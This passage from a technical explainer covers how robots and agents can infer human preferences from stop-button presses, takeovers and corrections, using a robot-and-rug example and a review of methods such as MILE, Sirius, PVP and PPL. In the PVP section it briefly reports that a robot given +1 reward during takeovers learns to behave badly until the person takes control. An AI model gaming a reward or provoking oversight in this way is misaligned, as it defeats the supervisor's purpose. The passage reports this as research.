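| 7 | −6 | 0.002 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | −9 | 0.0001 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 (no stop) | −5 | 0.007 | +4 | 54.6 |
| **Sum** | | **6.06** | | **64.6** |

A stop after step 4 has probability 1 / 6.06 = 0.165 under A and 1 / 64.6 = 0.0155 under B. The likelihood ratio is about 11 in favour of A, compared with 55 in the freeze-or-continue model.

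The ratio is smaller because someone who hates the rug has six equally good moments to stop, and step 4 is only one of them. The silences before step 4 also account for part of the difference. If we take those silences as given and look only at the moments from step 4 onwards, the ratio is 29, very close to the recursion's 30. The two nearly agree because, when the route is fixed and known, the recursion with Gumbel nudges gives exactly the same probabilities as a single Boltzmann choice among stopping times. They differ slightly because the recursion had the robot freeze on the rug, whereas here the run ends.

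The timing of a stop can separate two explanations that were indistinguishable in the freeze-or-continue model. One is that the person hates the rug, and the other is that the rug is harmless but a child is sleeping at step 9. A person worried about the child has nine good moments to stop, from 0 to 8, while a person who hates the rug has six, so a stop after step 4 favours the rug explanation by about 1.5 to 1. A stop after step 7 favours the child explanation by about 270 to 1.

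With enough repetitions, the pattern of stopping times reveals the reward step by step. Under this model:

P(stop after step t+1) / P(stop after step t) = exp(β · r(t+1))

If β is 1 and people stop the robot a twentieth as often after its first step onto the rug as they do at the edge, that step is worth −3 points. This assumes that whatever happens after the halt has zero value. If the robot stays on the rug after it halts, the exponent also includes the value of freezing in each place, which we have to learn from another source.

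The model's answer also depends, awkwardly, on how finely we divide the robot's run into steps. If we split every step into two half-steps without changing the route, the number of moments at which the person could stop nearly doubles. The ratio for a stop after step 4 then falls from about 11 to 6.6, even though nothing about the person or the rug has changed. This happens because the Boltzmann rule treats every possible stopping moment as a separate option.

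### How reliable is the person's timing?

β matters as much here as before. The ratio for a stop after step 4 is 2.7 if the agent assumes β = 0.5, and about 80 million if it assumes β = 5.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* tested this in simulation, on a ten-by-ten grid with tiles of four colours, where a tile's colour determined its reward. Simulated people with different values of β gave demonstrations, comparisons or stops. One learner always assumed β = 1, another estimated β from feedback about known reward functions, and a third knew the true value. When the simulated people were much noisier than β = 1, the first learner overestimated β and did clearly worse than the other two, which were about equally good. When the people were more reliable than it assumed, it underestimated β, but its behaviour hardly suffered.

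According to the paper, a high β makes the agent confident, and an agent that is confident about a mistake goes badly wrong. The paper also gives a proof that underestimating β is harmless with a perfect person, in the sense that the true reward function always remains among the best-fitting ones. This part is incorrect. The proof shows only that the person's choice is the best one under the true reward function, which does not imply that the true reward function is the best fit to the choice.

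The rug provides a counterexample. Suppose each step on it subtracts only 1 point, so that the whole route is worth +1 and a perfect person lets the robot finish. With β = 1, the formula gives finishing a probability of 0.29 under this true hypothesis and 0.85 under the false hypothesis that the rug carries no penalty. In the simulations, too, a learner that underestimated β behaved well but estimated the rewards less accurately. Erring on the low side of β is still sensible if the agent only has to choose a route, but it is less safe if someone wants to use the estimates to learn how much each thing matters to the person.

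None of this involved real stops, since the seven participants in the paper's user study gave demonstrations and comparisons but never pressed a stop button. In a further simulation, the simulated people undervalued later rewards when they chose a stopping time. Estimating β improved learning from their stops slightly, but not significantly. It is still unknown how noisy real people's stopping times are and whether a single β can describe them.

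### When patience runs out

In the models so far, the person looks ahead. Baur and colleagues model a person who looks back, and stops the agent once its mistakes have become too much. They measure each mistake by how far the action fell short of the best one available:

Δ(t) = value of the best action at step t − value of the action taken

Both values assume that the agent acts perfectly from then on. The shortfalls accumulate, but old ones fade, and the total determines the hazard, which is the chance that the person stops the agent at step τ if they haven't already:

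h(τ) = 1 − exp(−λ · sum of ρ^(τ−t) · Δ(t) over every t from 1 to τ)

The number λ expresses how strict the person is. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, expresses how well they remember. The probability of a first stop at step τ is the chance of no stop at any earlier step, multiplied by the hazard at τ:

P(stop at τ) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(τ−1)) · h(τ)

Baur and colleagues treat a run that ends without a stop as censored, a term from survival analysis. When a medical trial ends after five years, researchers know that a surviving patient lived for at least five years, but not how much longer. Likewise, a run without a stop shows only that the person's patience lasted at least until the end of the recording. The likelihood of such a run is the product of all its (1 − h) terms, so if it is full of apparent mistakes, the evidence that they weren't mistakes grows from weak in a short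 run to strong in a long one.

Suppose there is free floor alongside the rug, so the robot could step off at any point and still reach the goal on time. Each rug step is then a 3-point mistake under A and no mistake under B. In their simulations, Baur and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 and chose λ so that the exponent reaches 1 at the worst moment of a typical run. If our route is typical, λ is 0.3.

| After step | Accumulated mistakes under A | Chance of a stop under A |
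|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 6 | 3.00 | 59% |
| 7 | 3.30 | 63% |
| 8 | 3.33 | 63% |
| 9 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1% |

A run finishes without a stop 5% of the time under A and always under B, so a run with no stop favours B by a factor of 20.

In the table, a stop after step 4 is impossible under either hypothesis. A robot heading for the rug has done nothing wrong while it can still turn aside, so this model can't explain the stop that the earlier models explained best. If the last route around the rug had branched off before step 4, taking step 4 would have been the mistake, and a stop there would make sense.

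Second, the chance of a stop under B is zero throughout, so a single accidental press would rule B out, however many runs without a stop had supported it. Adding a small constant to the hazard to account for presses unrelated to the agent's behaviour would solve this.

With ρ at 0.1, mistakes barely accumulate, because each one counts for a tenth of its original weight one step later and a hundredth after two. In these simulations, the formula therefore describes someone who reacts to the latest mistake, though with a higher ρ it can describe someone whose patience gradually wears out. If ρ were 1, the chance of a stop after step 9 would be 93% instead of 10%.

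### What the simulated stops taught

Baur and colleagues combined stops with demonstrations, comparisons and ratings, and trained a neural network to find the reward function that best explained all of them. They simulated all the feedback, generating the stops with the same hazard formula that the learner used. They tested the method on three small grids and three standard control tasks: Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum), CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander.

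In one experiment, every learner received the same total number of feedback items, 256 for Lunar Lander and 64 elsewhere. The scores below are scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and a policy trained on the true reward function gets 100.

| Environment | Stops | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Ratings | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 16.9 | 45.4 | 59.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 |
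| Grid with sparse rewards | 15.0 | 60.7 | 70.0 | 64.7 | 52.9 |
| Grid with traps | 41.7 | 45.0 | 74.5 | 59.2 | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.8 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| CartPole | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lunar Lander | 69.3 | 115.7 | 47.5 | 56.6 | 112.4 |

Stops alone did worst in all three grids, and the reward functions learned from them were the furthest from the true ones. In Lunar Lander, though, stops beat comparisons and ratings. We can't learn much from the two easier control tasks, because every type of feedback was enough to solve them.

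Mixing stops with one other type of feedback lowered the score in eight of the nine grid comparisons, but the total amount of feedback was fixed, so adding stops meant giving up some of the other type. In another version of the experiments, Baur and colleagues added 256 stops in each grid without taking anything away, and the score rose in all nine comparisons. In the cliff grid, for example, adding stops to ratings raised the score from 41 to 73. Results outside the grids were mixed, and in Lunar Lander adding stops to demonstrations cut the score from 116 to 56. So in the grids at least, stops improved the score when added to other feedback and usually lowered it when they replaced some of that feedback. That is encouraging if stops arise during ordinary supervision, because people can then collect them without giving up other feedback.

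The researchers also tested a learner that overestimated how readily the person stops, assuming a λ twenty times too high. At the worst moment of a typical run, it would expect a stop 86% of the time when the true chance was about 10%, so it would infer a great deal of approval from a patient person's silence.

| Environment | Stops alone, correct rate | Stops alone, wrong rate | All four, correct rate | All four, wrong stop rate |
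|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 84.1 | 29.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 90.0 | 20.0 | 100 | 90.0 |
| Grid with traps | 46.1 | 46.1 | 95.3 | 100 |

The starting scores for stops alone are much higher in two of the grids than in the equal-budget experiment, probably because each type of feedback had its own fixed quantity here instead of a share of one total. In those two grids, the learner lost most of what it had gained when it assumed the wrong stop rate. In the third, every run with the wrong rate got the same score, which matched the score with the correct rate. The agent may have settled on one cautious behaviour, such as avoiding the traps without reaching the goal, whichever rate it assumed.

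When the learner had all four types of feedback, the wrong stop rate lowered its scores only a little. A wrong assumption about how reliable the demonstrations were lowered them far more, to 38, 50 and 73. The scores are averages over ten runs, with margins of error often above 10 points, so small differences mean little. Still, an agent that has only stops and silences depends heavily on knowing how patient its supervisor is, and other feedback can largely remove that dependence.

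### What a late stop means

Suppose the person doesn't stop the robot until after step 6, its first step onto the rug. The models imply different reasons for the stop.

If the person chose the stopping time with the whole route in view, hating the rug is a poor explanation, because someone who hated it would have stopped the robot at the rug's edge. The stop itself favours A by about 49 to 1, but the silences before it favour B by about 93 to 1, so together they favour B by about 1.9 to 1. Under this model, a new mistake further along the route is a better explanation. A sleeping child at step 9 explains this stop about 14 times better than the rug does.

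In the hazard model, the person stops the robot because of something it has already done. The step onto the rug has just used up the person's patience, and B is impossible. If the model had a longer memory, all the robot's mistakes since the start would contribute to the stop, including those the person had let pass at the time.

The third possibility is that the person decided to stop the robot at the edge but pressed the button too late. Suppose the robot halts zero, one or two steps after the decision, with equal probability, and the person makes no allowance for this. In the stopping-time model, the stop after step 6 then favours A by about 7 to 1, instead of favouring B. Systems that learn from takeovers often penalise the moments just before the person steps in, which accounts for recent mistakes and slow reactions, but not for a danger that still lay ahead.

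An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by changing the run. If delay is the cause, a robot moving at half speed should halt closer to the edge, because it covers less ground while the person reacts. If the person ran out of patience, removing the earlier mistakes should postpone or prevent the stop. If the person was worried about something further along the route, removing it should prevent the stop, even though the robot still crosses the rug.

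## What does a takeover say that a stop does not?

When a person takes the controls instead of pressing stop, the agent also sees what they do next, which can settle questions that no number of stops could. A robot stopped after step 4 can't tell whether the person minds the rug or fears for a child sleeping near step 9. If the person takes over, steers around the rug and then drives past the child to the goal, the rug is the better explanation, because someone worried about the child would gain nothing from that route.

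Suppose the effort, delay or awkwardness of stepping in takes away 2 points, β is 1, and the person can reach the goal on time using the free floor beside the rug. Under hypothesis A (each step on the rug loses 3 points), the person's route is worth +4 and the robot's continuation −5. Taking over gains 9 points and loses 2, so its probability is 0.999. If the child is the problem, both routes are worth −5, and the probability of a takeover is only 0.12. The takeover therefore favours the rug hypothesis by about 8 to 1, whereas a stop gave 1 to 1.

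The ratio against hypothesis B (the rug is harmless) is also about 8, well below the 55 for a stop at the same point. Someone who doesn't mind the rug gives up a goal worth 4 points by stopping the robot, but loses only 2 points for the effort of driving it to the goal.

### Three readings of a takeover

This calculation compared two whole routes, as Wang does with corrections to a robot arm. But a takeover has at least three possible readings:

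- The person's action is better than the agent's action at this moment.
- The person's control from here on is better than the agent's continuation.
- The agent has already got itself into a bad state.

All three are often true at once, but not always. Suppose that A is true and that each step of delay loses 1 point. The table lists three takeovers. For each one, it gives the advantage of the person's next action (if everyone acts well afterwards), the advantage of the person's whole route, and the points the robot had already lost.

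| Takeover | Advantage of next action | Advantage of whole route | Already lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the edge of the rug, the person steers aside | +3 | +9 | 0 |
| One step earlier, the person backs up for a better angle, then goes around | −1 | +8 | 0 |
| After the rug, the person drives the rest of the robot's own route | 0 | 0 | 9 |

At the edge of the rug, the person's action scores only 3 points more than the robot's, because the robot could still leave the rug after one step. When the person backs up first, their action is worse than the robot's, since the robot was about to cross free floor. The takeover is still well worthwhile, because the robot would have crossed the rug next. The person who takes over once the robot is past the rug has lost patience, and nothing they do improves on the robot's plan.

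An agent that treats every takeover as proof that the human's action was better would learn from the second case to back away from free floor. If it instead treated the steps before a takeover as mistakes, it would learn from the first case to avoid steps that were fine.

### How MILE models the decision to take over

*MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) gives the most explicit account of why a person steps in. It assumes that the person has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so the decision depends on what the person would do, what they expect the robot to do, and how much effort stepping in takes.

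The model starts with the person's preferred action, the one they would take if they had control. Let Q(a) be the total reward from taking action a now and acting well afterwards. The probability π(a) that the person prefers action a follows the Boltzmann rule, with Q(a) as the reward and β = 1.

The person also has a mental model of the robot, which assigns a probability to each action the robot might take. Averaging Q over those probabilities gives the value the person expects if they do nothing. With c as the intervention cost, the chance that they take over is:

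P(takeover | preferred action a) = Φ(Q(a) − expected Q of the robot's action − c)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which makes this a probit model. Since the robot can't see which action the person prefers, the overall chance of a takeover is the average of this formula over all actions, weighted by π(a).

Suppose the robot is at the edge of the rug and can either step onto it or steer aside, and the person is certain that it will step on. Under A, stepping on is worth +1 and steering aside is worth +4. Under B, both are worth +4.

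| Intervention cost | P(takeover) under A | P(takeover) under B | Ratio for a takeover | Ratio for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 0.500 | 2 for A | 20 for B |
| 1 | 0.938 | 0.159 | 6 for A | 14 for B |
| 3 | 0.476 | 0.001 | 350 for A | 1.9 for B |

The burden of intervening acts like the harm done by halting. As the burden rises, a takeover becomes stronger evidence and silence becomes weaker evidence. When the burden is 3, even someone who hates the rug lets the robot cross it about half the time. An agent that underestimates the burden will therefore mistake reluctance to intervene for approval.

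The action the person takes is further evidence, but the published formula for it contains a mistake. It multiplies π(a) by the overall chance of a takeover, as if the two were independent, although in the model that chance depends on the preferred action. The mistake barely matters if the person steers aside, but it does matter if they take over and then drive onto the rug anyway. At a cost of 1, the published formula makes this behaviour 1.8 times as likely under B as under A, but the correct figure is 10.5.

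### Training the policy and the mental model together

The robot knows neither Q nor what the person expects. Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid having to learn Q by using a property of the Boltzmann rule, that the difference between the logarithms of two actions' probabilities equals the difference in their values:

ln π(a) − ln π(a′) = Q(a) − Q(a′)

They can therefore write the whole takeover formula in terms of π, the person's way of acting. One neural network learns π and another learns the mental model. For continuous actions, such as arm movements, the training loss has two equally weighted parts. One measures how well the formula predicts whether the person took over at each step, and adjusts both networks. The other measures how well π predicts what the person did during takeovers, and adjusts only π. After training, the robot discards the mental model and follows π.

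Silent steps affect training because the formula predicts takeovers. If it predicts a takeover and none comes, training can either raise the value of the action the person presumably expected or change the estimate of what they expected. A single silent step doesn't show which of these is right. Korkmaz and Bıyık show each person three runs of the robot and train the mental model on the same three, to give it a reasonable starting point.

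They set the intervention cost by hand for each task instead of measuring it. In simulation, they choose it so that takeovers take up less than 30% of the steps. On the real robot, they set the cost to 70 and the standard deviation of the normal curve to 100. With these settings, the chance of a takeover is 24% even if the person expects the robot's action to be exactly as good as their own.

### What MILE achieved

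Korkmaz and Bıyık first tested MILE on Lunar Lander and three simulated robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. After a single round of training, MILE had or tied for the best result on every task. In a longer test on the drawer and peg tasks, with 20 rounds of one run each, MILE matched the simulated expert within 10 rounds and then surpassed it. However, the simulated expert used MILE's own formula to decide when to take over, so these tests can't show whether the formula describes people.

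The real-robot test avoids this problem. A person with a game controller supervised a robot arm that had to push an octagonal block through the matching hole in a wooden box. The arm's initial policy, trained on 120 demonstrations, couldn't complete the task. After four rounds of three supervised runs each, the success rate was 80%. The rival methods, which imitate the person's actions, barely improved the policy, if at all.

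Ten people then supervised the same task and took control for about 30 to 40% of the time. MILE predicted their takeovers better than either a rule that always predicts silence or an ordinary neural network trained on earlier rounds. Most participants rated its effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate.

MILE compares actions, so it would have trouble with the person who backs the robot up before going around the rug. It also uses only the current state and assumes that people predict the robot accurately. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge both limits and note that a person may wait for the robot to fail in a recoverable way before stepping in.

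### Which steps should the robot copy?

Many systems train the robot to copy good steps without modeling the person. They have to decide what to do with the steps around a takeover. HG-DAgger, an early method, keeps only the steps in which the person had control.

*Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) argues that takeovers mark a task's bottlenecks, the places where only a precise sequence of movements works, such as inserting a pod into a coffee machine. Its method, intervention weighted regression (IWR), trains on equal numbers of steps from the person and the robot. If the person controlled the robot 10% of the time, each of their steps counts nine times as much as one of the robot's. The robot's own steps are included to keep its behaviour from changing too abruptly between rounds.

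In a simulated task where an arm threads a rod through a ring, IWR succeeded in 87% of trials and HG-DAgger in 75%. Training on the same amount of additional data from full demonstrations gave 77%. When Mandlekar and colleagues applied IWR to the data collected with HG-DAgger, it still reached 87%, so the advantage came from how IWR used the data. On the coffee machine task, with three operators, IWR reached 88%, against 70% for HG-DAgger and 65% for full demonstrations.

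IWR still copies the robot's steps just before a takeover, which may be the mistakes that prompted it. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, remove them. Their system, Sirius, sorts the data into demonstrations, takeovers, the 15 robot actions before each takeover, and all other robot actions. Fifteen actions last about two seconds, which was their operator's average reaction time. Each step's weight is the share that its class should have in training, divided by its actual share:

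| Class | Example share of the data | Share in training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Sirius improved success rates over the best earlier method by 8% in simulation and 27% on real robots. In both simulated tasks, performance fell when Liu and colleagues treated the steps before a takeover like any other robot steps. But each task had only one operator, and the window of steps before a takeover might need to be different for someone with slower reactions or more tolerance for risk.

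A weight of zero makes the robot ignore these steps without teaching it to avoid them. This is a fairly safe way to act on the suspicion that the state was already bad. If the person took over at the edge of the rug because of what lay ahead, Sirius discards some good steps, but the robot has plenty of others. RLIF makes a stronger assumption by penalising the robot for provoking a takeover.

### High scores for the person, low scores for the robot

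Copying the person's action makes no use of the action they rejected. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) use both actions. Whenever a person takes over, their method, PVP, trains a network to assign a value of +1 to the person's action and −1 to the action it replaced. The robot then chooses the actions with the highest values.

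With the seemingly simpler scheme of giving the robot a reward of +1 during takeovers and −1 for the actions they replace, standard reinforcement learning can use only the +1. To process the −1, it needs to know what state the replaced action would have led to, but that action never ran. The robot can earn the +1 by behaving badly until the person takes control. In a preliminary experiment, robots trained this way learned nothing useful, however much the person helped.

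PVP extends its labels to other steps by making the value of each action approach a discounted version of the best value available in the next state:

value of the action now ≈ γ × value of the best action in the next state

The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1. With this step, cars in the MetaDrive simulator reached their destination in 86% of test runs after 40,000 training steps, of which people drove 14,600. Without it, the success rate was 22%. IWR reached 47% with more than twice as much human driving.

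The rule can also give a high value to a robot action that caused the trouble. If the action leads straight into a state where the person takes over, the best action in that state is the person's, which has a value of +1. The robot's action therefore gets a value of nearly +1, whereas Sirius would have ignored it.

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, adapted the method for physical robots as PVP4Real, adding a term that trains the robot to copy the person's actions directly. They trained a wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot from scratch. Each took about seven minutes of supervision and no more than 15 minutes overall. In a corridor, the trained robot avoided static obstacles in 85% of trials and moving people in 90%, compared with 50% and 45% for a robot that only copied demonstrations.

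The four-legged robot also learned to follow a person through a sharp turn that nobody had shown it. It succeeded in all 20 trials, while the robot trained on demonstrations failed every time. In ordinary demonstrations the person being followed rarely leaves the camera's view, so the robot trained on them had no examples of how to recover. Takeovers supply these examples because they start from the robot's mistakes.

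Both papers assume that the person's action is the right one. The PVP paper also has a theorem about the person's errors. It bounds the discounted number of unwanted actions during supervised training by:

(κ + ε · ψ) / (1 − γ)

Here κ is the rate at which the person misses a bad action, ε is the rate at which their own actions are bad, and ψ is the share of time they have control. The bound covers behaviour only while someone is supervising, so it doesn't limit how badly the robot might behave later if it has learned from poor corrections.

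### Carrying a takeover forward

PVP spreads a takeover's influence backwards, to the steps that led there. The algorithm in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, PPL for short, carries it forwards into states that the robot never reached. A person who takes over early keeps the robot out of danger, but as a result the robot gets no practice in the dangerous states. PPL fills the gap as follows:

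1. Once a second, the robot proposes an action, and PPL predicts the next ten states if the robot keeps repeating it.
2. The screen shows the predicted path, and the person either lets the robot continue or drives for the next second.
3. If the person takes over, PPL stores their action as an example to copy.
4. PPL also records that the person's action is better than the robot's in each of the first L predicted states.
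5. The robot trains on the copied examples and the recorded preferences together.

PPL models the preferences with the two-option Boltzmann formula, using the logarithm of the policy's probability for each action in place of reward. The predicted path isn't exactly what the robot would have done, because the robot can choose a new action as its surroundings change. A person may therefore take over to prevent a crash that the robot would have avoided.

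L is the preference horizon. Suppose the person takes over after step 4 and steers left around the rug. PPL copies the preference "left is better than straight on" to the robot's predicted positions after steps 5, 6 and 7. The preference is right at all three, because the next step straight on would land on the rug. After step 8 the rug is behind the robot, and the same preference would send it away from the goal.

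A theorem in the paper expresses the trade-off:

performance gap = O(√(training error + label error) + state mismatch)

State mismatch is the difference between the states in the preference data and those the robot visits when it acts alone. A longer horizon reduces this mismatch by covering more of the path ahead, but it also increases label error, because the person's current action becomes a worse guide to what they would do later. In MetaDrive, performance was best at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds, and declined with longer horizons.

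With a real person supervising and a budget of 10,000 steps, PPL reached a success rate of 76%, and the person drove for 2,900 of those steps. PVP reached 46% with 4,900 steps of human driving, and IWR reached 23% with 5,200. PVP reached 86% in its own paper after four times as much training, so these figures mainly show that PPL learns faster.

Further tests with a simulated expert suggest that both actions in the comparison matter, the robot's rejected action and the expert's correction. The full method reached 81%. Replacing the rejected action with a random one cut this to 38%, and replacing the correction with a random action cut it to 45%. A stop supplies only the rejected action. However, the simulated expert took over exactly when the predicted path led to a crash, left the road or was too slow, and its corrections came from a well-trained driving policy. Real people are less consistent,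 which the paper lists as a limitation.

### Is the person's action actually better?

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, checked these assumptions against real takeovers. Eight people familiar with remote control of robots each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks. This produced about 200,000 steps of data, about 40,000 of them under human control. For each task, the researchers also trained a high-performing reference policy and used its value estimates to score both the person's and the robot's actions.

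The person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the operator. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a label that is right 69.9% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. At 51.8% the ratio is 1.07, so the label provides almost no evidence about which action is better. PVP's labels of +1 and −1 don't account for these errors.

Longer stretches of human control weren't much better. In 83% of takeovers, the arm made slower progress toward completing the task than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30% it ended up further from success. The researchers estimated that, on average, the task would take 3.16 times as long after an action in a takeover as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in ordinary demonstrations. Perhaps people perform worse in takeovers because they start from whatever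 awkward position the robot has reached.

These scores may be too harsh. Many tasks have several good solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right, and the reference policy may undervalue a solution it seldom used. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute part of the gap between people and the robots' final policies to these differences in strategy. Even so, the results make it hard to defend the assumption that each human action is better than the one it replaced.

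The timing of the takeovers points the same way. If people were reacting to bad actions, the robot's actions should have scored worse just before takeovers than at other times, but the scores were nearly identical. What differed was recent progress, which had usually stalled or reversed. The researchers then compared three ways of predicting takeovers in data they had set aside:

| Prediction based on | Predicted takeovers that occurred | Actual takeovers predicted |
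|---|---|---|
| Chance, at the average takeover rate | 8% | 8% |
| A poor action by the robot | 11% | 45% |
| Poor progress over recent steps | 18% | 61% |

Progress was the best predictor of takeovers, but more than four in five of its alarms were false. The study's protocol may also have favoured it, since participants were supposed to step in when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow. A person can safely wait while a robot arm fails to grasp a can, but a driver can't wait for a crash, so takeovers in traffic presumably depend more on what is about to happen.

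Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, treats takeovers as hints about what to try. The robot learns from a separate reward for completing the task and receives a small bonus for steps in which the person had control. To keep the bonus from raising the estimated value of the mistakes that led to a takeover, the method uses two value estimates, one that leaves out the bonus and one that adds it only at the takeover. On a task where two arms insert a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of trials, while a method combining imitation with ordinary reinforcement learning never succeeded.

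Someone has to specify what counts as success for Q-OIL, so it can't learn from takeovers alone what the person wants. Its tests help explain why PVP and IWR can work well despite their assumptions. Imitation methods were competitive with Q-OIL when the simulated supervisor was perfect, but fell behind as the corrections got worse. A robot can also learn a good deal from corrections that are right more often than wrong, if there are thousands of them and the errors are unrelated. Errors from a habit that many operators share, such as always backing up first, would not average out.

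### Which reading survives?

The claim that the person's action is better than the robot's at that moment has the least support. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' data, it is often false and predicts the timing of takeovers poorly. The claim that the robot was already in a bad state fits their data better, if "bad" includes being stuck. But it can't explain why a driver takes over on a clear road because of a lorry ahead.

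The most defensible reading of a takeover is that the person expected to do better than the robot would if it continued, by enough to justify the effort. This reading covers both the stalled arm and the lorry, because a robot that has made no progress for several seconds will probably make none in the next few. It also allows for clumsy corrections, since a slow route to the goal is better than none. A reward-learning agent should therefore compare whole stretches of behaviour, account for the effort of intervening, and treat the person's route as acceptable but possibly far from the best.

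It is still unknown whether people are usually right in that expectation, because a takeover prevents anyone from seeing what the robot would have done next. Researchers could find out in a simulator by saving the robot's state at each takeover, letting the robot continue from there, and comparing its result with the person's.

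## What if the agent is wrong about what the person was comparing?

Waymo, which runs driverless cars, has tried to find out what its cars would have done if their human operators had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators at the wheel. After each takeover, the company loaded the car's position, speed and sensor recordings into a simulator and let the same software drive on for a few seconds. The simulated car touched nothing in more than 99.9% of cases.

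The operators weren't necessarily wrong, because only a tiny fraction of the takeovers involved safety. But even a perfect replay shows only what the car would have done, and the operator acted on what they believed it was about to do. A reward-learning agent that confuses the two can learn the opposite of what the person wants.

### A robot that was about to turn aside

Suppose our robot was never going to cross the rug. After step 4 it is heading straight for the rug, but it plans to turn onto the free floor at the edge and still reach the goal on time. The person can't see the plan, expects the robot to drive across, and presses stop. As before, each step on the rug loses 3 points under hypothesis A and nothing under hypothesis B, β is 1, and standing still is worth 0.

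| Continuation used to interpret the stop | Value under A | Value under B | P(stop) under A | P(stop) under B | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crossing the person expected | −5 | +4 | 0.993 | 0.018 | 55 for A |
| The detour the robot had planned | +4 | +4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1 |

If the robot uses its own plan, the stop looks like the same rare mistake under both hypotheses, so the robot learns nothing about the rug.

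The robot may also learn something false. Suppose it started with a 10% belief in hypothesis C and split the other 90% evenly between A and B. Under C, the rug is harmless but the floor beside it has wet paint, and driving through the paint would lose 9 points. The detour is then worth −5, so C is the only hypothesis that makes a stop likely. After the stop, the robot is 86% sure of the wet paint, and next time it will drive across the rug.

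The method of Jeon and colleagues leads to this mistake because it maps doing nothing to the robot's own planned trajectory. For punishment, they instead compare the robot's behaviour with the trajectory the person expected, citing evidence that people judge robots relative to their expectations. An agent should take the same care over what the person expected when it interprets a stop.

More supervision of the same kind won't expose the error. If the person had stayed silent, they would have seen the robot turn aside. The stop prevents the turn, so the person still believes that the robot was about to cross the rug. If the robot tries the detour again, the person will stop it in the same place, and the two stops together will favour wet paint over A by about 3,000 to 1. If it heads across the rug instead, the person will stop it there too, and the robot may conclude that the person doesn't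 want it to arrive at all.

People who supervise software agents also have to guess what an agent will do from its first few steps. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, includes one in which a user asked an agent to update a README file, a project's introductory document. The agent began running installation commands, and the user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. Perhaps the agent would have edited the file next. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who stopped an agent to prevent a mistake it had not yet made, particularly on tasks they had already had to repeat because of earlier errors. People may therefore keep stopping an agent because of its past errors even after it has improved.

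### How a robot's record changes the corrections

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise a robot arm through 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the matching hole. Participants could push the arm onto a different course at any time. If left alone, the arm would succeed in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. It moved in one of three styles: directly, in a "legible" way that exaggerates the motion to reveal the goal early, or in a misleading way that heads for other holes first. Each of the six combinations had ten participants.

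According to the paper, people were stricter with the competent arm. When it moved directly or legibly, they stepped in with about 15% of its path still to go, compared with 4 to 5% for the incompetent arm. They also made different mistakes. The last two rows of this table follow from the first two:

| | Incompetent arm | Competent arm |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
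| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Likelihood ratio for a correction | 44 for failure | 10 for failure |
| Likelihood ratio for no correction | 9 for success | 32 for success |

Wang and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that people would trust a competent arm and give it more leeway. To explain the result, they suggest that people hold a competent robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

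However, the published figures are inconsistent. The incompetent arm was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 trials. If people missed 11.3% of those, then about 5 of the roughly 21 trials they left alone, or a quarter, were failures, but the paper reports 4.1%. For the competent arm, the share should be about 1%, but the paper reports 7.1%. Swapping the two arms' labels in both measures gives expected shares of about 8% and 4%, close to the published 7.1% and 4.1%. Mislabeling is therefore a likely explanation, and if it runs through the whole analysis, the study supports the original prediction.

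Either way, a correction of one arm is several times stronger evidence than a correction of the other, so a learner needs information about what its past behavior has led people to expect.

The style of motion had no detectable effect on how accurately people judged whether a correction was needed. With ten people per combination, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, but it gives no evidence that readable motion alone will make a person's prediction match the robot's plan.

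### Working out what the person expected

Another approach is to infer the person's mistaken belief and allow for it. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, did this for beliefs about physics. Someone who steers badly may be steering well for the physics they imagine, and a learner that assumes the person knows the true physics will attribute the bad steering to their preferences.

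Their method has two stages. First, people perform several tasks whose reward functions the learner knows, and the learner searches for a set of beliefs about physics that would make their actions nearly optimal. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers the reward function on new tasks. In a simulated grid, this recovered accurate rewards from behaviour based on mistaken beliefs, while a standard method that assumed people knew the true physics failed. A method that tried to infer beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

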